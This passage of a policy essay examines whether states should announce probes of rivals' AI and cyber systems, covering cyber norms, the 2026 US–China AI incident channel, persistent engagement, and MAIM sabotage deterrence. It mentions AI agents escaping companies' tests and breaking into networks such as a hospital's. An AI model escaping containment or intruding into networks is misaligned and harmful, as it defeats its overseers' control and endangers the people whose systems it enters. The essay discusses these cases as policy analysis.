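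Missile tests also normally end on a state's own land or in the open sea, where the state has a right to carry them out, whereas a probe of a rival's network takes place inside the rival's computers. The nearest military equivalent would be landing an unarmed missile on the rival's air base to see how the defenses respond, and a day's notice of that would reassure few governments.

States can announce missile tests individually because there are few of them. China tested about 135 ballistic missiles in 2021, more than the rest of the world combined, and two offices with translators can handle that many notices. A single AI agent can try thousands of ways into a network in an hour, so a state would have to announce whole campaigns instead. If it said only that it would be testing power companies' intrusion detectors this month, a night-shift supervisor couldn't tell whether a particular alert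 was part of the test. But if it named the company, addresses and hours, the company could block the test.

A long period of notice would also help an attacker. Alberque and colleagues worry that India or Pakistan could hide a surprise attack among several announced tests, and the two countries' agreement allows only five days for a launch. Radar can at least show where a missile went, but a company that finds an announced intruder in its network can't easily be sure that the intruder left nothing behind for a later attack.

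Private testers also make unannounced probes harder to attribute. Private rockets don't cause the same problem, because the government licenses commercial space launches and can announce them, as the American notices under the Hague Code were to do. But no government knows about every student, security company and criminal who probes software from its territory. Even if two rivals announced all their official tests, an unannounced probe might come from a teenager, whereas a ballistic missile without a notice almost certainly comes from a state that chose not to send one.

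To keep targets secret, supporters of notice could propose that a state give a neutral government a sealed description of each test, to be opened only if the rival raised the alarm. This would prove that the description existed before the alarm, but not that it was complete. The state would also have to trust the neutral government with a list of its break-ins.

### AI tests that states could announce

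Notice works better for military trials of self-steering vehicles. If a navy sends thirty uncrewed boats into international waters near a rival's coast, the rival will probably see them and wonder what they are for. The navy could announce the area and dates and say whether the boats carry weapons. CNAS thinks rivals can check where such craft go and how they behave, and sometimes whether they are armed. Rivals probably can't tell whether software or a distant operator is steering, so an agreement to give notice shouldn't depend on that.

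Large military exercises that use AI are also suitable for advance notice, but the Vienna Document's thresholds mostly count soldiers and heavy equipment. An exercise with 2,000 small drones and 300 operators could alarm a neighbor without reaching any threshold, so a new agreement would have to count drones.

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that states could also invite rivals to watch demonstrations. A state might willingly demonstrate an armored vehicle that drives itself across a field, because visitors would see what it can do without seeing the software. Miotto expects states to refuse software inspections because these could reveal the software's weaknesses. He doubts that states will amend the Vienna Document soon, given Russia's war against Ukraine, so he recommends voluntary measures based on it.

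No state can give advance notice of an accident. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan before it crashed. India had hotlines to Pakistan but didn't use them, and it acknowledged the accident only two days later. Some Pakistani leaders still think it was deliberate. A military drone whose navigation software fails could cross a border in the same way. In such cases, Miotto wants states to use the Vienna Document's existing contacts for dangerous incidents, and Shugart wants them to tell each other when an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue". Either idea would help only if officials were willing to report an embarrassing failure quickly.

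A state can also test a rival's AI openly. It might fly a fighter close to a rival's drone to see which way the drone turns, which could reveal how the rival has programmed it. CNAS mentions such provocations as a possible way to gather intelligence. Announcing the test would spoil it, since the rival could keep the drone at home or change its software for the day. Rules like those of 1972 would suit this case better. The two air forces could agree on a minimum distance and a ban on blinding each other's sensors without having to say what they hoped to learn.

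## What states have agreed for cyber and AI incidents

States have agreed, mostly since 2013, on whom to contact after an incident and on a short list of things they shouldn't damage. If a power-grid operator finds an intruder in its network, for example, its government can look up a contact in many foreign capitals. But no two governments are known to have promised to warn each other before probing each other's software.

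| Agreement | Does it require notice before a test? | Does it help explain an incident afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | No | A little, since states should respond to requests for help |
| UN directory of contacts, 2024 | No | Yes, by listing people to call |
| UN Global Mechanism, 2026 | No | No, it is a place to negotiate |
| OSCE measures, 2013 and 2016 | No | Yes, through contacts and consultations |
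| US–Russia cyber line, 2013 | No | Yes |
| US–China understanding, 2015 | No | Partly, for cybercrime |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | No | Yes in principle, but it has no published rules |

A state could use most of these lines to announce a test if it wanted to. None is known to have done so.

### The UN's norms and its list of contacts

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should use computer networks in peacetime. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by them. Under these norms, a state shouldn't intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, or harm the emergency teams that deal with cyberattacks. It shouldn't knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful attacks, and it should help when another state asks it to stop one.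 The norm closest to disclosure is that a state should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

A rival's cyber command could send odd connection attempts to the grid operator's detector all night without clearly breaking any of these norms, as long as nothing stopped working. The countries that wrote the norms spy on each other and didn't outlaw spying. The norm about territory also has a gap when an AI agent escapes from a company's test, because the company's government probably doesn't know about the escape and so hasn't knowingly allowed it.

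A later group of UN experts partly filled this gap in 2021. They advised a state under attack to notify the state from which the attack seems to come. The notified state should acknowledge the message, which doesn't mean accepting blame. This procedure would work quite well for an attack by an escaped AI agent, except that the victim has to notice the attack and make contact first.

To make that call, the victim's government needs to know whom to contact. In May 2024 the UN opened a global directory in which each state can list a diplomat and a technical expert for cyber incidents, and more than a hundred states have joined. The UN's disarmament office sends the contacts a test message about every six months to see whether they answer. Officials change jobs, so the tests help governments find outdated contact details before an emergency, but they can't show whether a contact would admit to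 a break-in. Only participating governments can see the directory, and they don't publish what they send each other, so outsiders can't tell how much it has helped in a real incident.

States agreed in July 2025 to replace the UN's temporary working group on cyber security with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. It could in principle negotiate a rule on notice, but it decides by consensus, so a single state that wants to keep its probes secret could block the rule.

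### The OSCE's measures

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. They adopted their first cyber confidence-building measures in December 2013 and had 16 by 2016, all voluntary. Members tell each other how they see cyber threats, explain the terms they use, and name contacts. If an incident looks likely to cause political or military tension, a member can ask for consultations.

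Nearly the same states that adopted the OSCE's cyber measures announce large land exercises to each other under the Vienna Document, but the cyber measures contain no equivalent. They address misunderstandings, so they could do little once Russia had decided to invade Ukraine. China isn't a member of the OSCE, so it can't be the forum for an agreement between China and the United States, the two countries with the most powerful AI models.

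### American lines to Moscow and Beijing

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber threats. Their computer emergency response teams would share technical information about malicious software. The centers that already exchanged missile-launch notices would also relay urgent questions about cyber incidents. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator would have a secure phone line to a counterpart in Russia's Security Council.

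The best-known use came on October 31, 2016, when the Obama administration used the centers to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election. American officials later told reporters about the warning and described the Russian reply as noncommittal. The equipment evidently worked. Such a line is useful for asking whether an intrusion was an accident or the work of criminals, but the administration already thought it knew who was responsible.

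In the narrower US–China understanding of September 2015, both governments promised not to hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up ministerial talks and a hotline for any problems with those requests. The promise about trade secrets did not cover probing a rival's military software.

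The understanding's effect is unclear. The US security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped sharply, but the drop had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. By late 2018, the ministerial talks had lapsed and American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

### Proposals for AI

Cyber agreements cover an AI agent that breaks into a server, since the type of software makes little difference to the server's owner. They don't cover a military drone that misidentifies a fishing boat, or a rival state's worry about what a new model can do, so researchers have proposed separate measures for AI.

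*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes a long list of measures. It suggests that militaries talk to each other about the risks of AI and make public how seriously they take testing. It also proposes rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modeled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Other proposals are markings that identify such vehicles, areas where nobody would deploy them, and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

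They concede that explaining how the US military tests its AI might help a rival build weapons that work better, and that many of the measures would be hard to verify. Rules for encounters can also be exploited, because a rival who knows that a drone always turns away at 200 meters can use that to steer it. None of the measures involves announcing attacks on another state's systems, and the openness about testing concerns a state's own weapons.

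OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop in 2023 on the same problem as it applies to companies' general-purpose models. In the proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe six measures: a crisis hotline, a system for sharing reports of AI incidents, documents describing a model's abilities and limits, marks that identify AI-generated content, shared datasets and evaluations, and collaborative red-teaming, in which several parties attack a model together.

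Governments would use the hotline and the incident reports to explain events after they happened. Joint red-teaming is the only proposal here that involves attacking another party's AI, and it requires consent because a party has to provide the model. If American and Chinese testers ever did this together, each government would presumably provide a model whose weaknesses it was willing to reveal. The testers might still learn a good deal about each other's methods, and the officials involved would at least have met before the first emergency.

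The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has done more preparatory work. Ioana Puscas wrote a 2022 paper on how older confidence-building measures might carry over to AI. Her 2023 study sorted the dangers into two categories, faults in the technology and in how people use it, and effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Diplomats can use these categories to work out which danger a measure would reduce, but UNIDIR can't make commitments on behalf of governments.

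### A false start in Geneva

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI on May 14, 2024. Around nine officials from each side met for seven hours in Geneva, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Both sides said they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The director of the US AI Safety Institute led a presentation on how to evaluate and monitor models.

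At the talks, the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to a US spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others*. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Washington had announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods the same day. Two US officials told Bloomberg that the conversation was cordial, but it produced no concrete agreement and no date for a second meeting.

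Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks led to no regular dialogue. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that when officials discussed AI again in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

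### The agreement of September 2026, in two wordings

On September 20, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By then AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, so an accidental attack was a real possibility.

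President Donald Trump received Xi at the White House later that week. According to the American fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

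China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes a China–U.S. AI dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The promises in the Chinese and American versions match almost word for word, except for what they call AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use "artificial intelligence".

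The governments differ more in what they want from the talks. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents would use them to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan also points out that the White House didn't define "incident". The term might cover an escaped agent, but also a blackout caused by a buggy model or a robbery that a gang planned with a chatbot.

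### What happened in November

Some people in China expected the next round to fill in the details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the two sides still had to agree on: a common definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that didn't report. The account credited people involved in the Chinese negotiations with the plan to discuss specific problems in November, because there had been so little time in September.

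In a speech on November 10 describing the American plans, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare good practice for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The exchange on testing would cover how each country examines its own models, and the channel would carry alerts about accidents, so neither would give either country notice that an agency of the other was about to probe its AI systems.

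Bessent gave no start date for the U.S.-China alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side would do after an alert.

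Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control. It doesn't mention the incident channel. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington the next day, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

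The officials' own meeting was a separate event. Both sides had confirmed it for November 27, according to the Taiwanese outlet udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described it as upcoming. There is no public confirmation that the meeting took place. The two countries have agreed to have a channel, but neither government has announced any triggers or contacts for it.

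### Why the laboratories have to report first

Suppose an agent built by a Shanghai laboratory escapes from a test and gets into the network of a hospital in Ohio. The hospital sees traffic from a rented server in Singapore. The laboratory's engineers could explain it from their logs, but the Chinese government has no information about it. If Washington uses the channel to ask about it, the official in Beijing will truthfully answer that he doesn't know, and the Americans may well think he is lying.

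Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks they would probably also need technical staff for this work, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes.

Existing reporting rules weren't designed to warn another country about an AI incident. California's 2025 AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's emergency office, which doesn't handle diplomacy with China. Since November 2025, China has had much shorter deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, as short as an hour in serious cases. But those rules mainly concern organizations whose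 own networks are affected, and a laboratory whose agent has broken into someone else's network might not think they apply.

Companies could call each other directly, which would be quicker than going through governments, and they probably should when an agent is still loose. But OpenAI can't assure the Chinese army that an intrusion wasn't an American operation, and Beijing would have little reason to believe it. A full report might also describe how the model got out, which would be useful to a competitor. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so it will want to check what an incident report reveals. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

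Experts also differ on the threshold. Triolo expects that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Ohio case, Beijing would call under Triolo's trigger when the agent got in, while the hospital could still respond, whereas under Chan's it might not call until the hospital had stopped admitting patients. But agents may soon stray into foreign servers every day, and if each intrusion triggered an alert, officials would receive so many that they would stop reading them.

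### A symbol, or the start of something

Skeptics can point to many unanswered calls. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The two navies' safety talks under a 1998 agreement stopped in August 2022 because an American politician visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China seems to withhold contact to show displeasure, so it may not answer in the kind of crisis that calls for a hotline.

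Another weakness of the AI channel is that it grew out of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials with many other responsibilities, and a dispute over chips or rare earths could easily delay the AI dialogue. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the channel is within easy reach but that the two countries might not use it effectively.

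Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the two countries only have to accept that both are vulnerable, and don't need to trust each other first. Contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, but the procedures would have to be written first.

There is some historical support for his view. The American and Soviet risk reduction centers began handling cyber messages a quarter of a century after their first missile-launch notices. The US naval talks with China resumed, and the two sides met in Shanghai while Trump was in Shenzhen. A separate US–Chinese group on military crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So a limited arrangement can survive a period of poor relations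 and take on more functions.

The risk reduction centers grew because their staff had real messages to send every week. The AI channel looks more like the joint warning center in Moscow that never opened, because it has no routine traffic and nobody has publicly taken charge of it. The two governments could easily change that by each naming a duty officer and exchanging a test message every few months. They could also try the channel on a minor incident that would embarrass nobody.

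## The case for probing rivals in secret

Supporters of secret probing think governments are right not to warn each other before probing each other's software. If an air force announced that it would try to fool a rival's AI-run air defenses, the rival could take the system offline or fix it. The air force would learn little, and in a war its pilots would face a better system than they would have without the warning.

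A notice also reveals how much the sender already knows. If it names a system that the rival has never mentioned in public, the rival will realize that somebody found out about it, perhaps through an informant in the laboratory, and will start looking for the informant.

A notice requirement would also restrain only the governments that keep their word. Since a careful probe may never be detected, a government could sign an agreement, give notice of a few unimportant tests and keep the serious ones secret. A country that followed the rules would stop learning about its rival's weaknesses and get nothing in return.

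Some officials see cyber operations as a way to avoid violence. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian cyber official, describes them as a tool for use "below the level of armed conflict", before leaders have to turn to physical attacks. Secret knowledge can also be reassuring. Generals who have seen that a rival's much-advertised drone swarm doesn't work are less likely to demand a bigger swarm of their own.

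### Persistent engagement

The United States has had a doctrine along these lines, called persistent engagement, since 2018. It is based on the view that rivals are in each other's networks all the time, so the military can't wait for a serious attack and then retaliate. US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, tries to stay in constant contact with hostile hackers, learning their methods and disrupting their operations. A companion idea, "defend forward", means doing this as close as possible to where the attacks come from, which is often on a foreign network.

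Giving notice would fit badly with this doctrine even if a rival could be trusted, because there is no separate test to announce. An operator may spend months watching a network and act only when something changes.

The doctrine has outlasted changes of president. Erica Lonergan notes in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* that it was also integral to policy under Joe Biden. The White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* finds the strategy less new in its content than in how openly it treats offensive operations as a routine tool.

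Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command also defends American networks, so the total doesn't show how often it entered a rival's networks. Sutton said in September that commanders were asking for far more operations than the force could supply. According to The Record, she had earlier told lawmakers that a new Pentagon strategy would seek an advantage below the level of armed conflict.

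Private companies may soon join in. A presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026 set up a program that lets vetted companies collect intelligence from foreign networks and disrupt them, according to the Fair Observer opinion piece *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*. The memorandum is about international cybercrime, so it doesn't obviously allow a company to probe the Chinese army's AI. But a foreign government that finds an American company in its networks may not distinguish an operation against criminals from a probe of its military AI.

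Outsiders can't easily judge how much this secret work achieves. Donald Trump has said that a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the US operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If so, it would be a good example of secret access proving useful. But experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

### Missions that a host government invites

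Cyber Command also runs "hunt forward" missions, in which a foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders. The host decides what the team may see, much as a company does when it hires testers. A US general quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* said the aim was to use what the team learned on a partner's network to protect American ones. For example, if Russian hackers try a new tool in Lithuania, an American team there may find it before anyone uses it in the United States.

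SecurityWeek (2024) counted about five of these missions in 2018 and 22 in 2023. In September 2024, the commander of the force that runs them said that since 2018 it had deployed more than 60 times to 28 countries, including Albania, Canada and Zambia, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year* (2024). The force's description on the military media service DVIDS (2026) gives lower figures, more than 55 deployments to 27 countries, so one count is probably out of date or uses a different definition.

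| | Operation on a rival's network | Hunt forward mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows beforehand | The attacking government, and perhaps some allies | The host government too |
| What the Americans can learn | How the rival's own systems work and fail | Which tools the rival uses against others |
| What happens if a defender notices | A diplomatic dispute, or worse | A phone call to the team |

Hunt forward missions weaken the case for secrecy a little, because they show that a state can learn a good deal about a rival with the consent of everyone except the rival. But a team in Lithuania can find only what Russia has sent there, so it won't learn how the Russian army's targeting software behaves in fog.

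### What international law says about peacetime intrusion

Foreign courts rarely try military hackers for breaking local hacking laws. International law matters more between governments, and it has no general ban on peacetime spying.

According to the London institute Chatham House, states agreed at the UN in 2013 and 2015 that international law applies to cyberspace, including sovereignty and the ban on intervention. Intervention means coercing another state over something it has the right to decide for itself, such as how it runs its elections. Secretly reading a file isn't intervention because it doesn't coerce anyone. The separate ban on using force might cover a cyberattack that killed people or wrecked machinery as a bomb would, but it wouldn't cover reading a file either.

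Governments disagree about whether sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is itself a rule that an intruder can break. Britain says it is only a principle behind other rules, with no legal consequences of its own. The European Society of International Law calls Britain the "arch sceptic" and reports that most states that have published a position accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Those states interpret it differently, and Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts their views into three models.

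The disagreement affects how a victim can respond to an intrusion. If sovereignty is a rule, an intruder that breaks it is legally responsible, and the victim may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be illegal but are allowed to make the offender stop. If sovereignty is only a principle, the victim of a quiet intrusion can complain, expel some diplomats or spy back, but it has no legal claim.

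Even those who accept the rule disagree about spying. According to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), the African Union says that spying on data stored on a state's territory violates that state's sovereignty even if it does no harm. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, think a violation requires some harmful effect. The article agrees with the African Union, noting that the ordinary rule has traditionally not required harm. For example, a foreign police officer who crosses the border to search a house violates sovereignty even if she breaks nothing.

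| View | Copying files from a rival's military AI | Making the AI stop working |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Violates sovereignty | Violates sovereignty |
| Most Tallinn Manual experts | Doesn't violate sovereignty unless it does harm | Probably violates sovereignty |
| Britain | Breaks no rule of sovereignty | Illegal only if it amounts to intervention or force |

With AI, it can be hard to say when harm begins. If a prober adds misleading examples to a rival's training data, nothing may go wrong until the rival uses the model two years later. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the harm occurred when the prober changed the data or when the model failed.

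None of these views requires a state to announce its spying. The law on countermeasures does involve notice. Except in urgent cases, a state should normally call on the offender to stop and tell it what response is planned. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said his government didn't accept that it must always give this warning before responding to a secret cyber intrusion. He argued that a warning could reveal what Britain is able to do, which is close to the general argument for secrecy.

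Supporters of secret probing can therefore argue that the law doesn't clearly forbid it, but their rivals can make the same argument. An American official who thinks harmless intrusions are legal can't easily call it illegal when a Chinese team does the same to an American system.

### Islamic State's servers in allied countries

In 2016 the US government argued over whether to give notice before a cyber operation, and the argument is unusually well documented. In Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command planned to break into accounts that Islamic State used to publish propaganda, delete the material and lock the group out. Many of the servers were outside the war zones of Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon listed about 35 countries that might host some of the material, including allies in Europe.

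Nakashima (2017) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* that CIA director John Brennan, secretary of state John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and intelligence chief James Clapper wanted to notify the countries hosting the servers, especially allies. Their agencies relied on those countries to help catch terrorists and criminals, and didn't want to lose that help. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without telling them first.

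Defense secretary Ash Carter, Cyber Command chief Michael Rogers and Joseph Dunford, the country's top general, said the Pentagon already had the authority to act and didn't need to give notice. They expected no harm to anyone else's data. They also argued that word of the plan could leak, which would warn Islamic State and help other adversaries learn what Cyber Command could do.

Germany, a close ally, was the hardest case because it still resented the 2013 revelations that the United States had listened to Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls.

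The government notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six. Nobody seems to have won the argument outright. The operation was due to start at the end of September but began in November. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that declassified files show at least one agency formally objected to the plan. Some officials also feared that deleting the material would spoil other agencies' efforts to spy on the group, so the argument about allies may have caused only part of the delay.

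None of these accounts reports that a notified ally leaked the plan. According to the declassified files, an adversary "exploited" an opportunity connected with the operation, but censors blacked out the details. The incident could have had nothing to do with the notices.

Cyber Command judged that the operation had taken up Islamic State's time and resources, according to Marks in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*. About a month in, US intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored its files or moved them to new servers. Outside researchers saw fewer propaganda releases that winter, but couldn't tell whether hackers or bombs were responsible. It's hard to argue from this result that complete secrecy would have been worth offending Germany.

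The Pentagon's frustration with the long consultations over the operation helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen the rules in 2018, Volz reports, and Cyber Command later used the operation as a model for its work against Russian election interference. The new rules reduced the number of agencies that review an operation, which may also have made it less likely that anyone will speak up for an ally.

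The 2016 argument shows that keeping an operation secret from its target and keeping it secret from an ally are separate decisions. A government that wants to probe a Chinese system through a rented server in Germany can tell Germany without telling China, but it has to trust Germany to keep quiet. Carter's side doubted that allies could be trusted to do that. The argument offers little guidance on whether to notify a rival, since nobody proposed telling Islamic State.

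### How a rival's military AI fails

Supporters of secrecy have a stronger argument with military AI than with websites. Islamic State could restore a deleted video within days, but a weakness in an AI system can last for years if the other side doesn't know about it. Suppose a rival's drones mistake a certain kind of painted roof for a missile launcher. A general who knows this can draw attacks away from real launchers just by painting roofs that way. If the rival finds out, its engineers can retrain the drones, and the general may not learn that the decoys have stopped working until a war starts.

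Retraining can also remove a weakness by accident or introduce a new one. A new version may no longer be fooled by the roof but may have started to ignore small boats. A state that wants up-to-date knowledge therefore has to keep probing, which fits persistent engagement better than a single announced test.

A prober can sometimes study a rival's AI without breaking into a military network. It can examine a crashed drone, test an open-weight model on its own computers or watch an exercise from a ship. These methods are slower and may miss the version that matters, but a government that wanted to avoid a crisis could try them first without giving up any secrecy.

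The case for secrecy is weakest when the rival's failure would hurt the prober too. If American hackers found that a Chinese early-warning system could mistake a flock of birds for incoming missiles, keeping quiet would preserve an advantage that no government should want to use. The United States would be safer if China fixed the flaw. It could warn China without saying how it knew, perhaps by publishing research on the same kind of mistake in a civilian system. China might suspect a trick, but its engineers could check the warning.

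Two rivals could also keep their probes secret but tell each other which systems they will not probe, most obviously nuclear command. Neither could verify the other's promise, but the promises would make it more embarrassing to be caught probing those systems and would give cautious officials on each side a reason to refuse such a probe.

### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some writers want states to be ready to break a rival's AI, as well as learn about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. It proposes that states deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured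 destruction of the nuclear age.

One argument is that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the technology. It could dominate them if it kept control, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before finding out which would happen. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the race.

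The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defense. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from a hypersonic missile. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could interfere during construction or threaten a different target. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation, whether or not they realize it.

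Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to a wider conflict. The lower steps need secrecy. They also share the worry that only honest parties will follow rules. They dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because, without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on itself.

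But the proposal also includes a lot of communication between rivals. States should make the steps on the ladder clear to each other, so that a rival doesn't mistake sabotage for the start of something larger. Each should know that the other is ready to act. They should also reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

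Hendrycks and colleagues even want inspections. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let its rival see that a data center runs only chatbots for the public, and AI inspectors might one day confirm this without revealing any secrets. Inspection needs the owner's consent, but an owner threatened with sabotage isn't very free to refuse. On this plan, governments would keep particular operations secret but be open about the circumstances in which they would carry them out.

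Secret sabotage is hard to combine with an open threat. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for a saboteur. But a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck won't be deterred and will try again. A government that has been told to expect sabotage may blame a rival for every ordinary fault. To make the threat work, the saboteur might have to admit what it did and lose the advantages of secrecy.

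Other researchers doubt the arrangement would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that something like it may happen by default, but says each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. If American spies could see into Chinese laboratories but Chinese spies could not see into American ones, Beijing would have to guess how far ahead the Americans were, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

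*Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits the proposal with slowing both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. Its main objection is that sabotage risks military escalation, even if governments keep missiles as a last resort. It also considers the possibility that AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage. Missiles would then be the only credible threat left, and a state without covert options would have to choose between bombing a data center and doing nothing.

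The understandings against fortification would only partly help with this. Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to be secure against terrorists and disloyal employees but don't think they can keep out a superpower. Many of the same security measures would work against both kinds of threat. A company that tightens its security because its own agents keep escaping would also be harder for a foreign government to sabotage, which would weaken deterrence even if nobody intended it.

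## Does notice stop a test from being misread as an attack?

If a government secretly probes a rival's AI and the rival notices, the rival's officials will want to know whether the intruder is looking around or preparing an attack. In a crisis, they may have only a few hours to decide. Supporters of notice think a message sent beforehand would make the officials more likely to conclude that the probing is harmless. The message can do this only if the officials believe it and the intruder's purpose is what worries them.

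### The cybersecurity dilemma

Since the 1950s, scholars of international relations have used the term "security dilemma" for the way two peaceful states can make each other less safe. One buys weapons to defend itself, and the other, unsure why, buys its own. Buchanan applies the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He argues that states break into each other's networks partly to protect themselves, and that a state that finds an intruder has no good way of telling whether the intrusion is defensive.

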